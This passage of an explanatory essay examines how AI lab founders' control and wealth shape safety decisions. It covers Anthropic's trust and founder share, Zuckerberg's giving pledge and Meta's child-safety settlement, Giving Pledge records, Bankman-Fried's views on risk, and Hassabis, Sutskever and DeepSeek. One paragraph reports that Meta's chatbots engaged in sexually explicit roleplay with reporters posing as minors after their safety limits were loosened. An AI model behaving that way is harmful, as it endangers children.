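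If the four trust-elected directors dismissed Amodei, Founder LLC couldn't vote them out, because ordinarily only the trust can elect or remove those directors. But the other founders run Anthropic's computing, much of its research and its daily business, and they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did to bring Altman back. The trust would probably have a better chance of making the dismissal last if the founders disagreed about Amodei.

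The trust's influence over safety also depends on whom it chooses. In thezvi's view, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL. Both have run large organisations, which may help them question management, but neither became known through work in AI.

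Like SpaceX, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, in its case because the trust elects most of the board, so it doesn't need an independent nominating and governance committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust still has the final say over its four board seats.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

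After reading the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' formal votes come from Class E shares, and by this account each employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of shares they have pledged to charity.

NDTV Profit's summary supports part of this. It describes Class E as a class for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on limited matters. But it mentions neither the link to pledges nor a way to overrule the trust, so for now both claims rest on thezvi's reading.

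Even a narrow power of this kind could matter a great deal, because the trust holds four of the seven seats. According to thezvi, one of those four has more complicated rules than the others. If founders and employees could take that seat, the trust would lose its majority.

Class E would also give a formal say to employees with different incentives from those who helped bring Altman back to OpenAI. Many of OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares, whereas the Anthropic employees with the most Class E votes would be those who had promised the most shares to charity. They would have less personal wealth at stake, although Anthropic's donation match gives them a reason to want a high share price for their charities' sake.

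Employees' votes might still be a weak check on the founders. Former employees told NDTV's columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk to other staff. In a dispute between the founders and five outside trustees, many employees would probably trust the founders. That would be useful if the trustees had made a serious mistake or no longer cared about the mission, but dangerous if they were trying to stop the founders from making a serious mistake.

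### When founders leave

A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for "cause", according to The Straits Times. So if the board dismissed Amodei for cause, he could also lose his vote over the Class F share.

Because of the limit on sales, control is not entirely separate from money. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% whatever the founders own, but a founder who cashes out may lose the right to help direct it. The Straits Times gives no threshold and mentions only sales. If donations counted too, a founder who kept the 80% pledge might have to give up their vote. Anthropic is unlikely to have intended this, since it describes the pledge in the same prospectus. A limit on sales alone would make more sense, because it would stop a founder from selling shares, keeping the money and continuing to govern.

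As founders leave, fewer people control the 50.1%. With five left, three could direct the share, and with three left, two could. It starts to expire only after the number of founders has been below three for 90 days. A 450-day transition follows, so the whole process takes about a year and a half, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the founders' successors also count toward the minimum, so the share could last after most of the original seven have left.

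A supermajority of the founders can also end the share early by redeeming it. Otherwise it has no time limit. Amodei is 43, so he and his colleagues could run Anthropic this way for decades. According to thezvi, the share should outlast the date when Anthropic expects the "singularity", the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. If so, the seven will have control during the years they consider most dangerous, and the rules for replacing them will matter only afterwards.

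Class E shares disappear along with the Class F share. The board then splits into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors face election each year. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually. Anthropic has long worried about authoritarian or criminal groups getting hold of advanced AI, which gives it a reason to slow down any takeover.

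The trust would still elect its four directors. Before the listing, Anthropic's investors had what Fortune calls a "kill switch", which let a supermajority of them terminate part of the structure. Under the new rules, shareholders can take back the trust's seats only after the founder share is gone, and only with the support of 85% of all Class A shares. That threshold is very hard to reach because many small shareholders never vote.

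The founders own about 22% of Class A shares, enough to block a vote that requires 85% approval by themselves. If they gave away four-fifths of those shares and the votes attached to them, they would have about 4.5% and could no longer block such a vote. They could keep more influence by retaining the votes on donated shares, as Amodei has on those in donor-advised funds.

If the trust's Class T share also disappeared or came under the control of people who would misuse it, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public purpose. But a legal duty to consider the public leaves directors wide discretion to decide what the public needs.

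### Protection from investors, or power without a check

Anthropic defends the structure as a way to make decisions that investors might punish. It says in the prospectus that it has chosen not to develop image and video generators, which could have made money, to devote its computing power to research and safety. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. With Founder LLC in place, shareholders who disliked such decisions couldn't replace the Amodeis as directors or pass a proposal against their wishes.

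Anthropic warns that its decisions may conflict even with shareholders' long-term financial interests and "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". It also warns that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may want different things than other shareholders do. Lawyers include such warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic will give up money for safety.

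The examples also don't show that Anthropic needed the founder share, because it made both decisions before the share existed. It kept fighting the Pentagon even after the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk in March 2026, a label usually reserved for firms linked to hostile governments. But Anthropic was a private company then, with no public shareholders who could campaign against its leaders. The share may prove more useful now that it has them.

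Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specialises in valuing companies, called the arrangement "deviously self-serving" and said that buyers should demand a much larger discount. After the listing he described Anthropic's governance as "one designed in hell for shareholders", according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. He thought the founder share was even more powerful than a golden share, which governments use to keep a veto over companies they have privatised.

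Damodaran's complaint is about shareholders, and what is bad for them can be good for everyone else. But if he is right about the discount, the founders gave up money to keep control. Every 1% off the offering price reduced the value of each founder's holdings by almost $200 million. Accepting a large discount would be good evidence that they valued control more than money.

Like Musk at SpaceX, Anthropic's founders seem to have obtained control without visibly giving up a fortune. Investors reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, and it set the price at $83, above both the range it had first proposed and Damodaran's estimate of $77. The price might have been higher without the founder share, but nobody can observe that.

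For people outside the company, the more serious concern is that the founders could make a terrible decision and bear little of the loss. If a reckless launch caused an accident that halved Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value, the seven founders would bear about $69 billion of the $750 billion loss with their present holdings. After giving away 80% of their shares, they would bear about $14 billion, less than 2% of the loss, and would still have their majority.

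Each founder would still lose about $2 billion, half of what they had kept in Anthropic. But the more the founders' decisions depend on their beliefs about AI, the more it matters that shareholders who think those beliefs are wrong cannot stop them with a vote.

Sharing control among seven people offers some protection from one person's bad judgment. But the founders have worked together for years, and the NDTV column argues that such a close group is likely to choose consensus over criticism. A four-to-three vote can check Amodei only if some of the others are willing to oppose him. They showed that they can stand up to a chief executive when they left OpenAI, but they left together and have stayed together since.

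In May 2026, before news of Founder LLC came out, Whitehead argued in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that AI companies were abandoning the usual safeguards against one person's unchecked control, including effective board oversight and succession plans, at unprecedented speed. She conceded that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. Anthropic has kept more of these safeguards than SpaceX has, since an outside trust elects most of its directors and the company has rules for replacing its founders. But the trust has yet to show publicly that it will overrule the founders on a major safety decision.

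The founders also face financial pressure that voting control can't remove. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power, and about $70 billion is due within a year. Its cash and the money from the listing would cover roughly a quarter of the total, according to The Business Times. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that if a company buys computing power for tenfold growth and gets only fivefold growth, or gets the growth a year late, "you go bankrupt". If a long safety delay held back revenue, suppliers could demand payment or better terms.

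## Earlier giving pledges: Mark Zuckerberg, the Giving Pledge and Sam Bankman-Fried

Anthropic's co-founders have had little time to keep or break their promise to give away 80% of their wealth. Other founders made similar promises ten or fifteen years ago, and their records can help show whether people keep these pledges and whether a pledge changes how the donor runs the company. Mark Zuckerberg is the closest match because he heads Meta, which trains its own AI models, and has promised to give away an even larger share of his fortune.

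### Zuckerberg's 99% promise

In December 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. Ogg (2015), in *Mark Zuckerberg to Give His Fortune Away Without Punishing Shareholders*, reprints the filing in which Facebook explained the plan to investors. Zuckerberg would "gift or otherwise direct" nearly all of his shares, or the after-tax proceeds from selling them, to philanthropy, public advocacy and other activities for the public good.

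This is looser than a promise to donate to charity. The couple set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) as a limited liability company, which can make for-profit investments, lobby and contribute to political campaigns. They get no tax deduction for moving shares into it, but they keep control of the shares and have to disclose much less than a foundation would, according to *The Giving Pledge at 15*, an Institute for Policy Studies study by Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025). When the couple want to make a grant, CZI gives money to a separate foundation, which pays it out.

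Moving a share into CZI therefore changes very little, since Zuckerberg still decides how to vote it and when to sell it. The donors who put 4.6 million Anthropic shares into donor-advised funds made a firmer commitment, because they can't take the shares back.

Collins and colleagues estimate that the couple gave $9.8 billion to charity between 2010 and 2025. CZI puts its grants at $7.22 billion, but the couple also gave through other channels, especially before CZI existed. The $9.8 billion is more than twice what they were worth in 2010, which was $4 billion. But their fortune had grown to $243 billion by July 2025, so they had given away only about 4% of what they would otherwise have had. At their average pace since 2010, they would need more than 350 years to give away 99% of their fortune. Zuckerberg is 42 and promised only to do this in his lifetime, so he hasn't broken the pledge,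 but he will have to give much faster to keep it.

He has been more careful to keep his votes. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. In *Meta AGM Results*, the newsletter corpgov puts Zuckerberg's votes at 3.42 billion, and the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) imply a total of about 5.62 billion. He therefore has 61% of the votes with about 13.5% of the shares.

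If Zuckerberg's Class B shares become ordinary one-vote shares when he gives them away, he needs to keep about 9% of Meta to hold a majority of the votes. He could give away roughly a third of his stake and stay in control, but not the 99% he pledged. He will eventually have to choose between the pledge and his majority, unless he leaves most of the shares in the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) and counts that as directing them to the public good.

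In 2016 Zuckerberg tried to avoid choosing between giving away shares and keeping control, as Anthropic's founders later did with their Class F share. Facebook proposed giving every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they owned, according to its *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016). Two-thirds of his wealth would then have been in non-voting shares, all of which he could have given away without losing any control. In *Note from Mark Zuckerberg* (2016), he wrote that the plan would let him keep "founder control" and fund scientists, teachers and doctors sooner.

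Some shareholders sued. In their complaint, which the law firm Chimicles (2016) published, they called the shareholder vote a foregone conclusion because Zuckerberg already held 60.1% of the votes. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017. By then the share price had risen so much that Zuckerberg said he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control for at least another twenty years. He now has about a fifth fewer shares than in 2015, but his portion of the votes has hardly changed.

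The couple's early grants went to causes including immigration, criminal justice and education policy, but CZI now mostly builds data, tools and AI models for biologists, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2025 Zuckerberg said that Biohub, CZI's group of biology institutes, would be the main focus of the couple's giving, Fortune (2025) reports. CZI then laid off staff as it moved further from its original causes, according to Fortune (2026).

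Critics have pointed out that CZI dropped its liberal causes around the time Meta ended its diversity programmes, which pleased Republicans who had attacked both. But in 2016 Zuckerberg had already listed curing all diseases among his goals, and he may think the science grants worked best. A promise to give away a percentage of one's wealth leaves the donor free to choose causes that also suit the company.

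### Child safety at Meta

If Zuckerberg counts only the unpledged 1% of his shares as his own, each $1,000 change in Meta's value changes his wealth by $1.35, less than half of what Jensen and Murphy found for ordinary chief executives. His pay adds almost nothing, since he receives a salary of $1 a year, no bonus and no new shares, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He has also held most of his stake for two decades and can't easily lose his job. Someone who thinks that short pay horizons and personal wealth make leaders careless would expect him to be unusually careful.

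Dozens of American states accused Zuckerberg's company, Meta, of designing features that it knew would keep children and teenagers using Facebook and Instagram compulsively, and of misleading the public about the danger. Meta agreed to settle in August 2026, a week after the trial began. The settlement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

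News reports say Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over social media claims. That includes $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and just over $1 billion for Texas under a separate agreement, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta must pay only $12.19 billion of the $17.1 billion, over ten years, unless other platforms accept similar terms. Meta denied all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American.

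The guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, or 1.5% of Meta's operating income in 2025. Even if Meta paid the full $18 billion, Zuckerberg's share of the cost would be about $2.4 billion, or 1% of his fortune in July 2025. If the states were right about the harm, children and their families bore most of it, and shareholders bore only a little.

Some of the accusations concern Zuckerberg's own decisions. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) describes internal research from 2021 that linked Instagram's beauty filters to poor self-image and body dysmorphia among teenagers. Someone at Meta formally proposed banning the filters, and Zuckerberg refused. Under the settlement, Meta must stop offering filters that imitate cosmetic procedures to anyone under 18.

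Proxy Impact also cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta's AI chatbots engaged in sexually explicit roleplay with reporters posing as minors. Zuckerberg had reportedly overruled employees who objected when Meta loosened the chatbots' safety limits to increase traffic. If the report is accurate, he chose growth over caution in a decision about AI safety.

Proxy Impact presented only one side because it was campaigning for a shareholder proposal. Lawyers for the states had expected to question Zuckerberg, but the settlement ended the trial, so that jury never judged his role. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. New Mexico's attorney general says the national settlement is weaker than what his state had already won (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement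 leaves out the child protections New Mexico already*).

The Straits Times presents the settlement as a warning about founders who ignore their investors, since Meta had resisted shareholder activists on child safety for years. Meta's shareholder votes in May 2026 only partly support this. Proxy Impact's proposal that the board study whether executive pay could depend on child safety got 3.4% of the votes. corpgov calculates that without Zuckerberg's shares, it would have got only 11.1%, while support for a proposal to end Meta's ten-vote shares would have risen from 26.5% to 85.2%.

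Other investors wanted to take away Zuckerberg's extra votes, but most of them did not want the child-safety study. The study would have had little effect on Zuckerberg anyway, because his salary is only $1, which leaves almost no pay to make conditional.

Zuckerberg's case shows that a 99% pledge, a long pay horizon and secure control are not enough to make a founder cautious. The pledge may still have had some effect, since Meta might have behaved worse without it. Zuckerberg may still care about the money he has promised, because CZI's future budget depends on Meta's share price. Or he may have cared mainly about Meta's growth and its competition with rivals such as TikTok, motives that a pledge doesn't change. Social media is an imperfect guide to advanced AI, where the worst accidents could also harm the lab's leader.

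### How often signatories keep the Giving Pledge

Zuckerberg and Chan also signed the Giving Pledge, the campaign that Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett founded in 2010. Signatories promise half of their wealth, which they can give during their lives or in their wills. The campaign doesn't check whether they keep the promise, so Collins and colleagues tried to find out from tax records, press reports and donors' statements.

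By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed the Giving Pledge, 194 of them American. The researchers focused on the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, counting each couple or family once, and on all 22 American signatories who had died. For each donor, they divided lifetime giving by that giving plus remaining wealth. Someone who had given away $3 billion and had $7 billion left would score 30%.

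Of the living signatories from 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given away at least half of their wealth. They had given about $4.8 billion and had $2.9 billion left. John Arnold is also a director of Meta. The 32 signatories who were still billionaires had given an average of 17.8%. Many of them had given large sums but were still richer than in 2010, as the group's combined wealth had grown by 283%.

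The signers who had died had done better. Eight of the 22 gave at least half, and the 22 gave 43% on average. Thirteen fell short, and the study doesn't report the result for the remaining one. Some of the estates are still unsettled. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft with Gates, died in 2018 with $20 billion, and it may be years before anyone knows how much of it reaches charity.

The headline of Lutz's *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (2025) summarized these results as "only 9 of the 256" signatories following through. That is unfair, because the researchers never calculated a score for most of the 256, and the living can still keep their promise in their wills. The percentages for the living also leave out seven signatories who stopped being billionaires largely because they gave so much away, and some of them may have passed 50%. The results for the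 dead are the better test, and most of the signatories who had died had not given half.

The researchers count a gift as soon as it reaches a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, even if no working charity has yet received any of it. About $164 billion of the $206 billion given by the 2010 signatories went to private foundations. At least another $5 billion went to donor-advised funds, and the real figure is probably higher because these funds don't have to name their donors. Counting only money that reached working charities would probably have lowered the scores.

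The campaign told Fortune that the study had excluded gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. That is wrong about the fulfilment figures, which count the Arnolds' giving, for instance, even though most of it went to their own foundation. The campaign also complained that the data are incomplete, which is fair, and the researchers admit it. The researchers want higher taxes on large fortunes and work for what The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) calls a progressive think tank, but readers can check the numbers without sharing those views.

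Signing the Giving Pledge is a poor guide to generosity. George Soros never signed, yet Forbes estimates that he has given away 76% of his net worth, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett, a signatory (Fortune, 2026).

Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. Collins and colleagues estimate that he had given $8.4 billion by 2025, when he was worth $364 billion, for a score of 2.3%. His SpaceX stake alone has since been worth about $740 billion, so he would need to have given billions more to keep that score.

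Most of his giving went to his own foundation or to donor-advised funds. His largest gift was $5.7 billion in Tesla shares in 2021, when he faced a very large tax bill. The researchers estimate that the gift could have saved him about $2.8 billion in income tax. Some of the foundation's grants went to causes with a personal connection to him, such as a school his children attended and a group fighting traffic on the road he took to work.

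Altman signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024 with his husband, Oliver Mulherin. Little is publicly known about how much they have given, and two years is too short a time to judge them. Altman held no shares in OpenAI when he signed, so he had no direct financial interest in the company for the pledge to reduce. If the board later gives him a large stake, the pledge will cover at least half of that wealth too.

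Collins and colleagues did not study how signatories ran their companies, so their figures can't show whether a promise to give makes a founder more careful.

### Bankman-Fried's argument for risk

Sam Bankman-Fried thought his plans to give away his money justified taking more risk. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm, and was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism. He said he would give away nearly everything he earned, and he signed the Giving Pledge in 2022.

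Bankman-Fried argued that an extra dollar is worth almost as much to a rich donor as to a poorer one, because a donor can always find more people to help. On Twitter in December 2020, he imagined someone with $100,000 who was offered a bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. A person with logarithmic utility would stake about $10,000, but Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000, because the value of extra money to him barely declined as he got richer.

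If every dollar is worth the same, Bankman-Fried should have staked all $100,000. By the same reasoning, he should keep betting everything as long as the odds are slightly favourable. He discussed a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast in 2022. He was willing to play repeatedly, with some caveats about whether the new worlds created by winning would really add value.

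If a player stakes their whole fortune on each round of that game, the expected amount rises by 2% per round. After ten rounds, the expected fortune is 22% larger than at the start, but the player has only about one chance in 840 of being 1,024 times richer and otherwise has nothing. A person with logarithmic utility would stake only 2% of their wealth each round.

The assumption that every dollar is equally useful is doubtful even for a donor. A person who gives a little to a large cause can make that assumption, but Bankman-Fried was one of the main funders of several small fields. The first million dollars in such a field can pay for its best projects, while later millions have to go to weaker ones. Organisations also plan around a large donor, so losing him hurts more than doubling his money would help. After FTX failed, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund could not pay grants it had promised.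 Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have since learned not to depend too heavily on one funder, according to KSL.

FTX failed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange was about $8 billion short. Alameda had taken customers' money and used it for investments, loan repayments and donations, among other things. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he once said he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world, as long as winning made it more than twice as good.

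Her testimony suggests that he meant what he said about taking risks. But it is hard to blame the fraud on his promise to give. His argument was about how much of their own money donors should risk, and it did not justify risking his customers' deposits or lying to them about it. Many people who never pledged anything to charity have committed similar frauds. He may have taken the money because he expected to do good with it, or because he wanted to save his companies, and his philosophy may have been mostly an excuse.

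His case does show that a promise to give money away does not necessarily make a leader cautious, and that a leader can use it to justify recklessness. The head of an AI lab who reasoned as he did could put other people at risk without stealing anything, because in most places it is legal to release a model that has a small chance of causing a disaster. The people harmed could not avoid the risk by withdrawing their money, as FTX's customers could try to do.

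## Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever: lab leaders who cite science

Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever describe AI mainly as a scientific problem. They say much less about money than Bankman-Fried, who said he wanted it so that he could give it away. Hassabis sold his lab, DeepMind, to Google in 2014 and has been a Google employee ever since, so his bosses can overrule him on when to release a product. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a lab that promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI more capable than people at almost everything. He has no boss there, but he depends on investors for the billions of dollars he needs.

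### DeepMind's sale and its failed bid for independence

Reports of what Google paid for DeepMind range from $400 million, according to Sifted, to $650 million. Hassabis sold because Google promised to let DeepMind concentrate on research, according to the interview series Huge Conversations. The founders reportedly also asked for two safety conditions: an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on military uses.

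Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. Hassabis is said to have refused its offer, which would suggest that he cared about more than the price. But according to other reports, Facebook ended the talks in 2013, in which case he gave up nothing by choosing Google.

Hassabis gave up control once Google owned the shares. He could complain about a broken promise or resign, but he couldn't outvote anyone. DeepMind's managers then spent years trying to get some control back. They wanted an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were developing, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that they also suggested a partial spinout.

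Google ended the negotiations in late April 2021. It had put billions of dollars into AI, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw the technology as the key to the company's future. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The board could still catch mistakes, but it was unlikely to stop something Google's leaders badly wanted to do.

DeepMind's managers had little to bargain with because DeepMind depended on Google for its money and computers. By contrast, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, Microsoft had already promised them jobs.

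DeepMind's leaders probably weren't after money, since a nonprofit-like structure would have limited what anyone could earn from the company. They may have wanted power, because they would have run the independent lab themselves. They may also have sincerely feared control by one company, much as Musk, an early DeepMind investor, feared in 2017 that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship.

### Why Hassabis says he builds AI

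Hassabis has wanted since childhood to build an AI that could answer basic questions about the universe, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He sums up the plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." He was a chess prodigy at four, programmed AI for games, and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In a conversation published as Hassabis and Manyika (2026), he said he realised during the doctorate that he worked best as a scientist, forming and testing hypotheses, though he also cares about practical results.

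His record supports this account, since someone interested only in revenue might have picked an easier product than protein structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists once had to work out slowly in the laboratory. Researchers can now use a database of more than 200 million predicted structures, and the work won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports.

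But Hassabis also likes to win. People who know him told an interviewer that he can't stand losing even a game of table football. When the interviewer asked what it would take to win the AI race, he said that winning "means helping humanity steward AGI into the world safely". He may mean this and still want to be the person who does it. That would be a legacy motive, and it could make him reluctant to let another lab reach AGI first, particularly as he now expects AGI within two to three years.

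Little is public about Hassabis's pay or shareholdings, because American companies have to disclose the pay of only a few top executives. Even if he had owned all of DeepMind when Google bought it in January 2014, and had taken the full $650 million in Google shares, he would have owned at most about 0.17% of Google, which was then worth about $380 billion. Each $1,000 change in Google's value would have changed his wealth by $1.70, about half of what Jensen and Murphy found for ordinary chief executives. He may have received many more shares as pay since then, but he is unlikely to own enough of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for one delayed AI model to cost him much.

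### After Google set the deadlines

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google went into what it called a "code red". In April 2023, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. The merged lab was meant to win the AI race for Google. Before the merger, according to Sifted, DeepMind had been largely free to pursue research with no immediate use.

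Hassabis later told an interviewer that, if he'd had his way, "I would have left AI in the lab for longer". He said he would have done more projects like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. The remark fits what DeepMind worked on before ChatGPT, although he had nothing to lose by making it once the decision was no longer his.

The remark is better evidence of his scientific priorities than of caution. He would have delayed chatbots because he found other uses of AI more valuable, and any safety benefit would have been a by-product. A leader with this motive might well hurry to release an AI system that could cure cancer.

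After Google decided to compete with OpenAI, Hassabis could still choose which projects got researchers and computers, and argue for more testing before a launch. He could have resigned in protest, but Google would then have appointed someone else, perhaps someone less worried about the risks. So his motives probably had more effect on Google's other AI work than on when it released a chatbot.

Hassabis has continued to work on science through Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun out in 2021 to design drugs with AI and which he still runs. Thrive Capital led a $2.1 billion investment in the company in May 2026, and Alphabet took part. If he owns shares in Isomorphic, they may give him a more direct financial interest in AI than his Alphabet shares do.

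In August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would give up the daily management of DeepMind. He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, now runs DeepMind, as the title of The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* indicates. Hassabis therefore probably now has less say over launch dates, however much he would like to delay launches.

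Hassabis can still try to influence governments. In October he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The same article cites a report that he had warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards. The two views are consistent, since a badly written rule might not prevent the incident. But his employer would also benefit if governments waited.

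### Sutskever's fortune at a rival lab

Sutskever's best-documented wealth is his stake in OpenAI, which competes with his own company. Press estimates of its value have varied, but he testified in May 2026 that it was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.8% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, so a 5% fall in the valuation would cost him about $350 million.

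Sutskever no longer works at OpenAI, so his stake in it can't make the company reckless. The stake does make him less dependent on the success of his new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), because he would still be a billionaire if SSI never earned anything. And if SSI took many of OpenAI's customers, his OpenAI shares would lose value, offsetting some of his gain.

Sutskever put his OpenAI shares at risk when he helped fire Altman in 2023. If he held the same 0.8% then, his stake was worth about $700 million at the $86 billion valuation that investors were about to pay. His part in the firing is one of the few cases in which the head of a frontier lab has acted against a large financial interest of his own, even though he soon changed his mind. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he stood by his role at the trial, though he also said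 of OpenAI that he "didn't want it to be destroyed".

### A lab that promised no products

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with investor Daniel Gross and researcher Daniel Levy. The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", according to Fortune (2024). Their first product would be safe superintelligence. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports that Sutskever meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety.

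This was an attempt to remove the pressure that the pay-horizon argument describes, because a company with nothing to launch can't cut short its testing to meet a launch date. But SSI still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It described safety and capabilities as problems to solve "in tandem", according to Fortune (2025).

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion the following spring at a valuation of $32 billion. The Decoder reports that even its investors had seen little of its research. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, then invested $5 billion in July 2026, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*.

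These rounds add up to $8 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* attributes the same total to The Economist. Calcalist says that SSI had already raised about $7 billion before Nvidia invested, which would bring the total to about $12 billion. The $8 billion figure matches the known rounds better.

A columnist at The Information argued that Sutskever and Gross had so little interest in revenue that their backers should treat their money as a donation. Yet the first investors made large gains on paper, because the company's valuation rose more than sixfold within months, without any sales. A lab with no products can still make its shareholders rich if it persuades the next investor that its research is promising. Sutskever may feel some pressure to show progress before each funding round, much as other founders do before a launch.

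Two of SSI's investors, Google and Nvidia, also have a reason to want it to grow, because they can make money from its experiments even if SSI never sells anything. Google supplies it with large numbers of AI chips, and Nvidia's latest chips are part of a plan to increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year.

#### The offer from Meta

In 2025 Meta tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever turned it down. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left to work on AI at Meta, and Sutskever took over and vowed to keep the company independent, according to Ashcroft in *Ilya Sutskever snubbed Meta takeover and takes helm at Safe Superintelligence*. Both had co-founded SSI with the same mission, so the mission alone can't explain why only Sutskever stayed.

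Sutskever's refusal suggests that he valued running his own lab more than a quick payout. He may not have given up money in the long run, because SSI might have become worth far more. He had also seen how power worked inside OpenAI, and he may have known what happened to DeepMind's hopes of independence.

#### Signs of a change of plan

Sutskever seems to have softened his position on products in a November 2025 interview. A trader on the prediction market Manifold, commenting on *SSI/Ilya ship an AI before July 2026?*, described this as a shift toward "gradual release", but saw it as a change in philosophy rather than a sign that a product was coming. Gradual release could help with safety, because people would find faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrived, and it would also give SSI something to sell.

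When SSI announced Nvidia's investment, it said its research had become "worth scaling". Some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product by August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One of them, Gavin Baker, said the first model would come out within days, but it didn't. As of 14 November, SSI had released no model, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

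So far, Sutskever has kept his original promise. But outsiders can't tell how much restraint this took, because they don't know whether SSI has had anything worth releasing. They can't check its safety research either. With other labs, customers and independent researchers can at least find some of the faults by using the products. If SSI built a superintelligence in private, almost everyone would have to rely on the judgment of a few dozen employees and whatever investors or officials they chose to consult.

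### Liang Wenfeng's majority at DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023, has said that curiosity rather than profit drives the company. DeepSeek grew out of a research unit at his hedge fund, so he was already rich when he started it. He also owns a far larger share of his lab than Altman, Brockman or Anthropic's founders own of theirs. His stake was 67.4% in November 2026, down from 81.65% in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

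The latest funding round, of about 100 billion yuan, implied that DeepSeek was worth $86 billion. Liang gains or loses $674 for every $1,000 change in its value. If a safety delay cut that value by 5%, he would lose about $2.9 billion, three times as much as Amodei would lose from the same percentage fall at Anthropic. Curiosity may still motivate Liang, but with a stake this large he would probably have to make a deliberate effort to be indifferent to the company's value.

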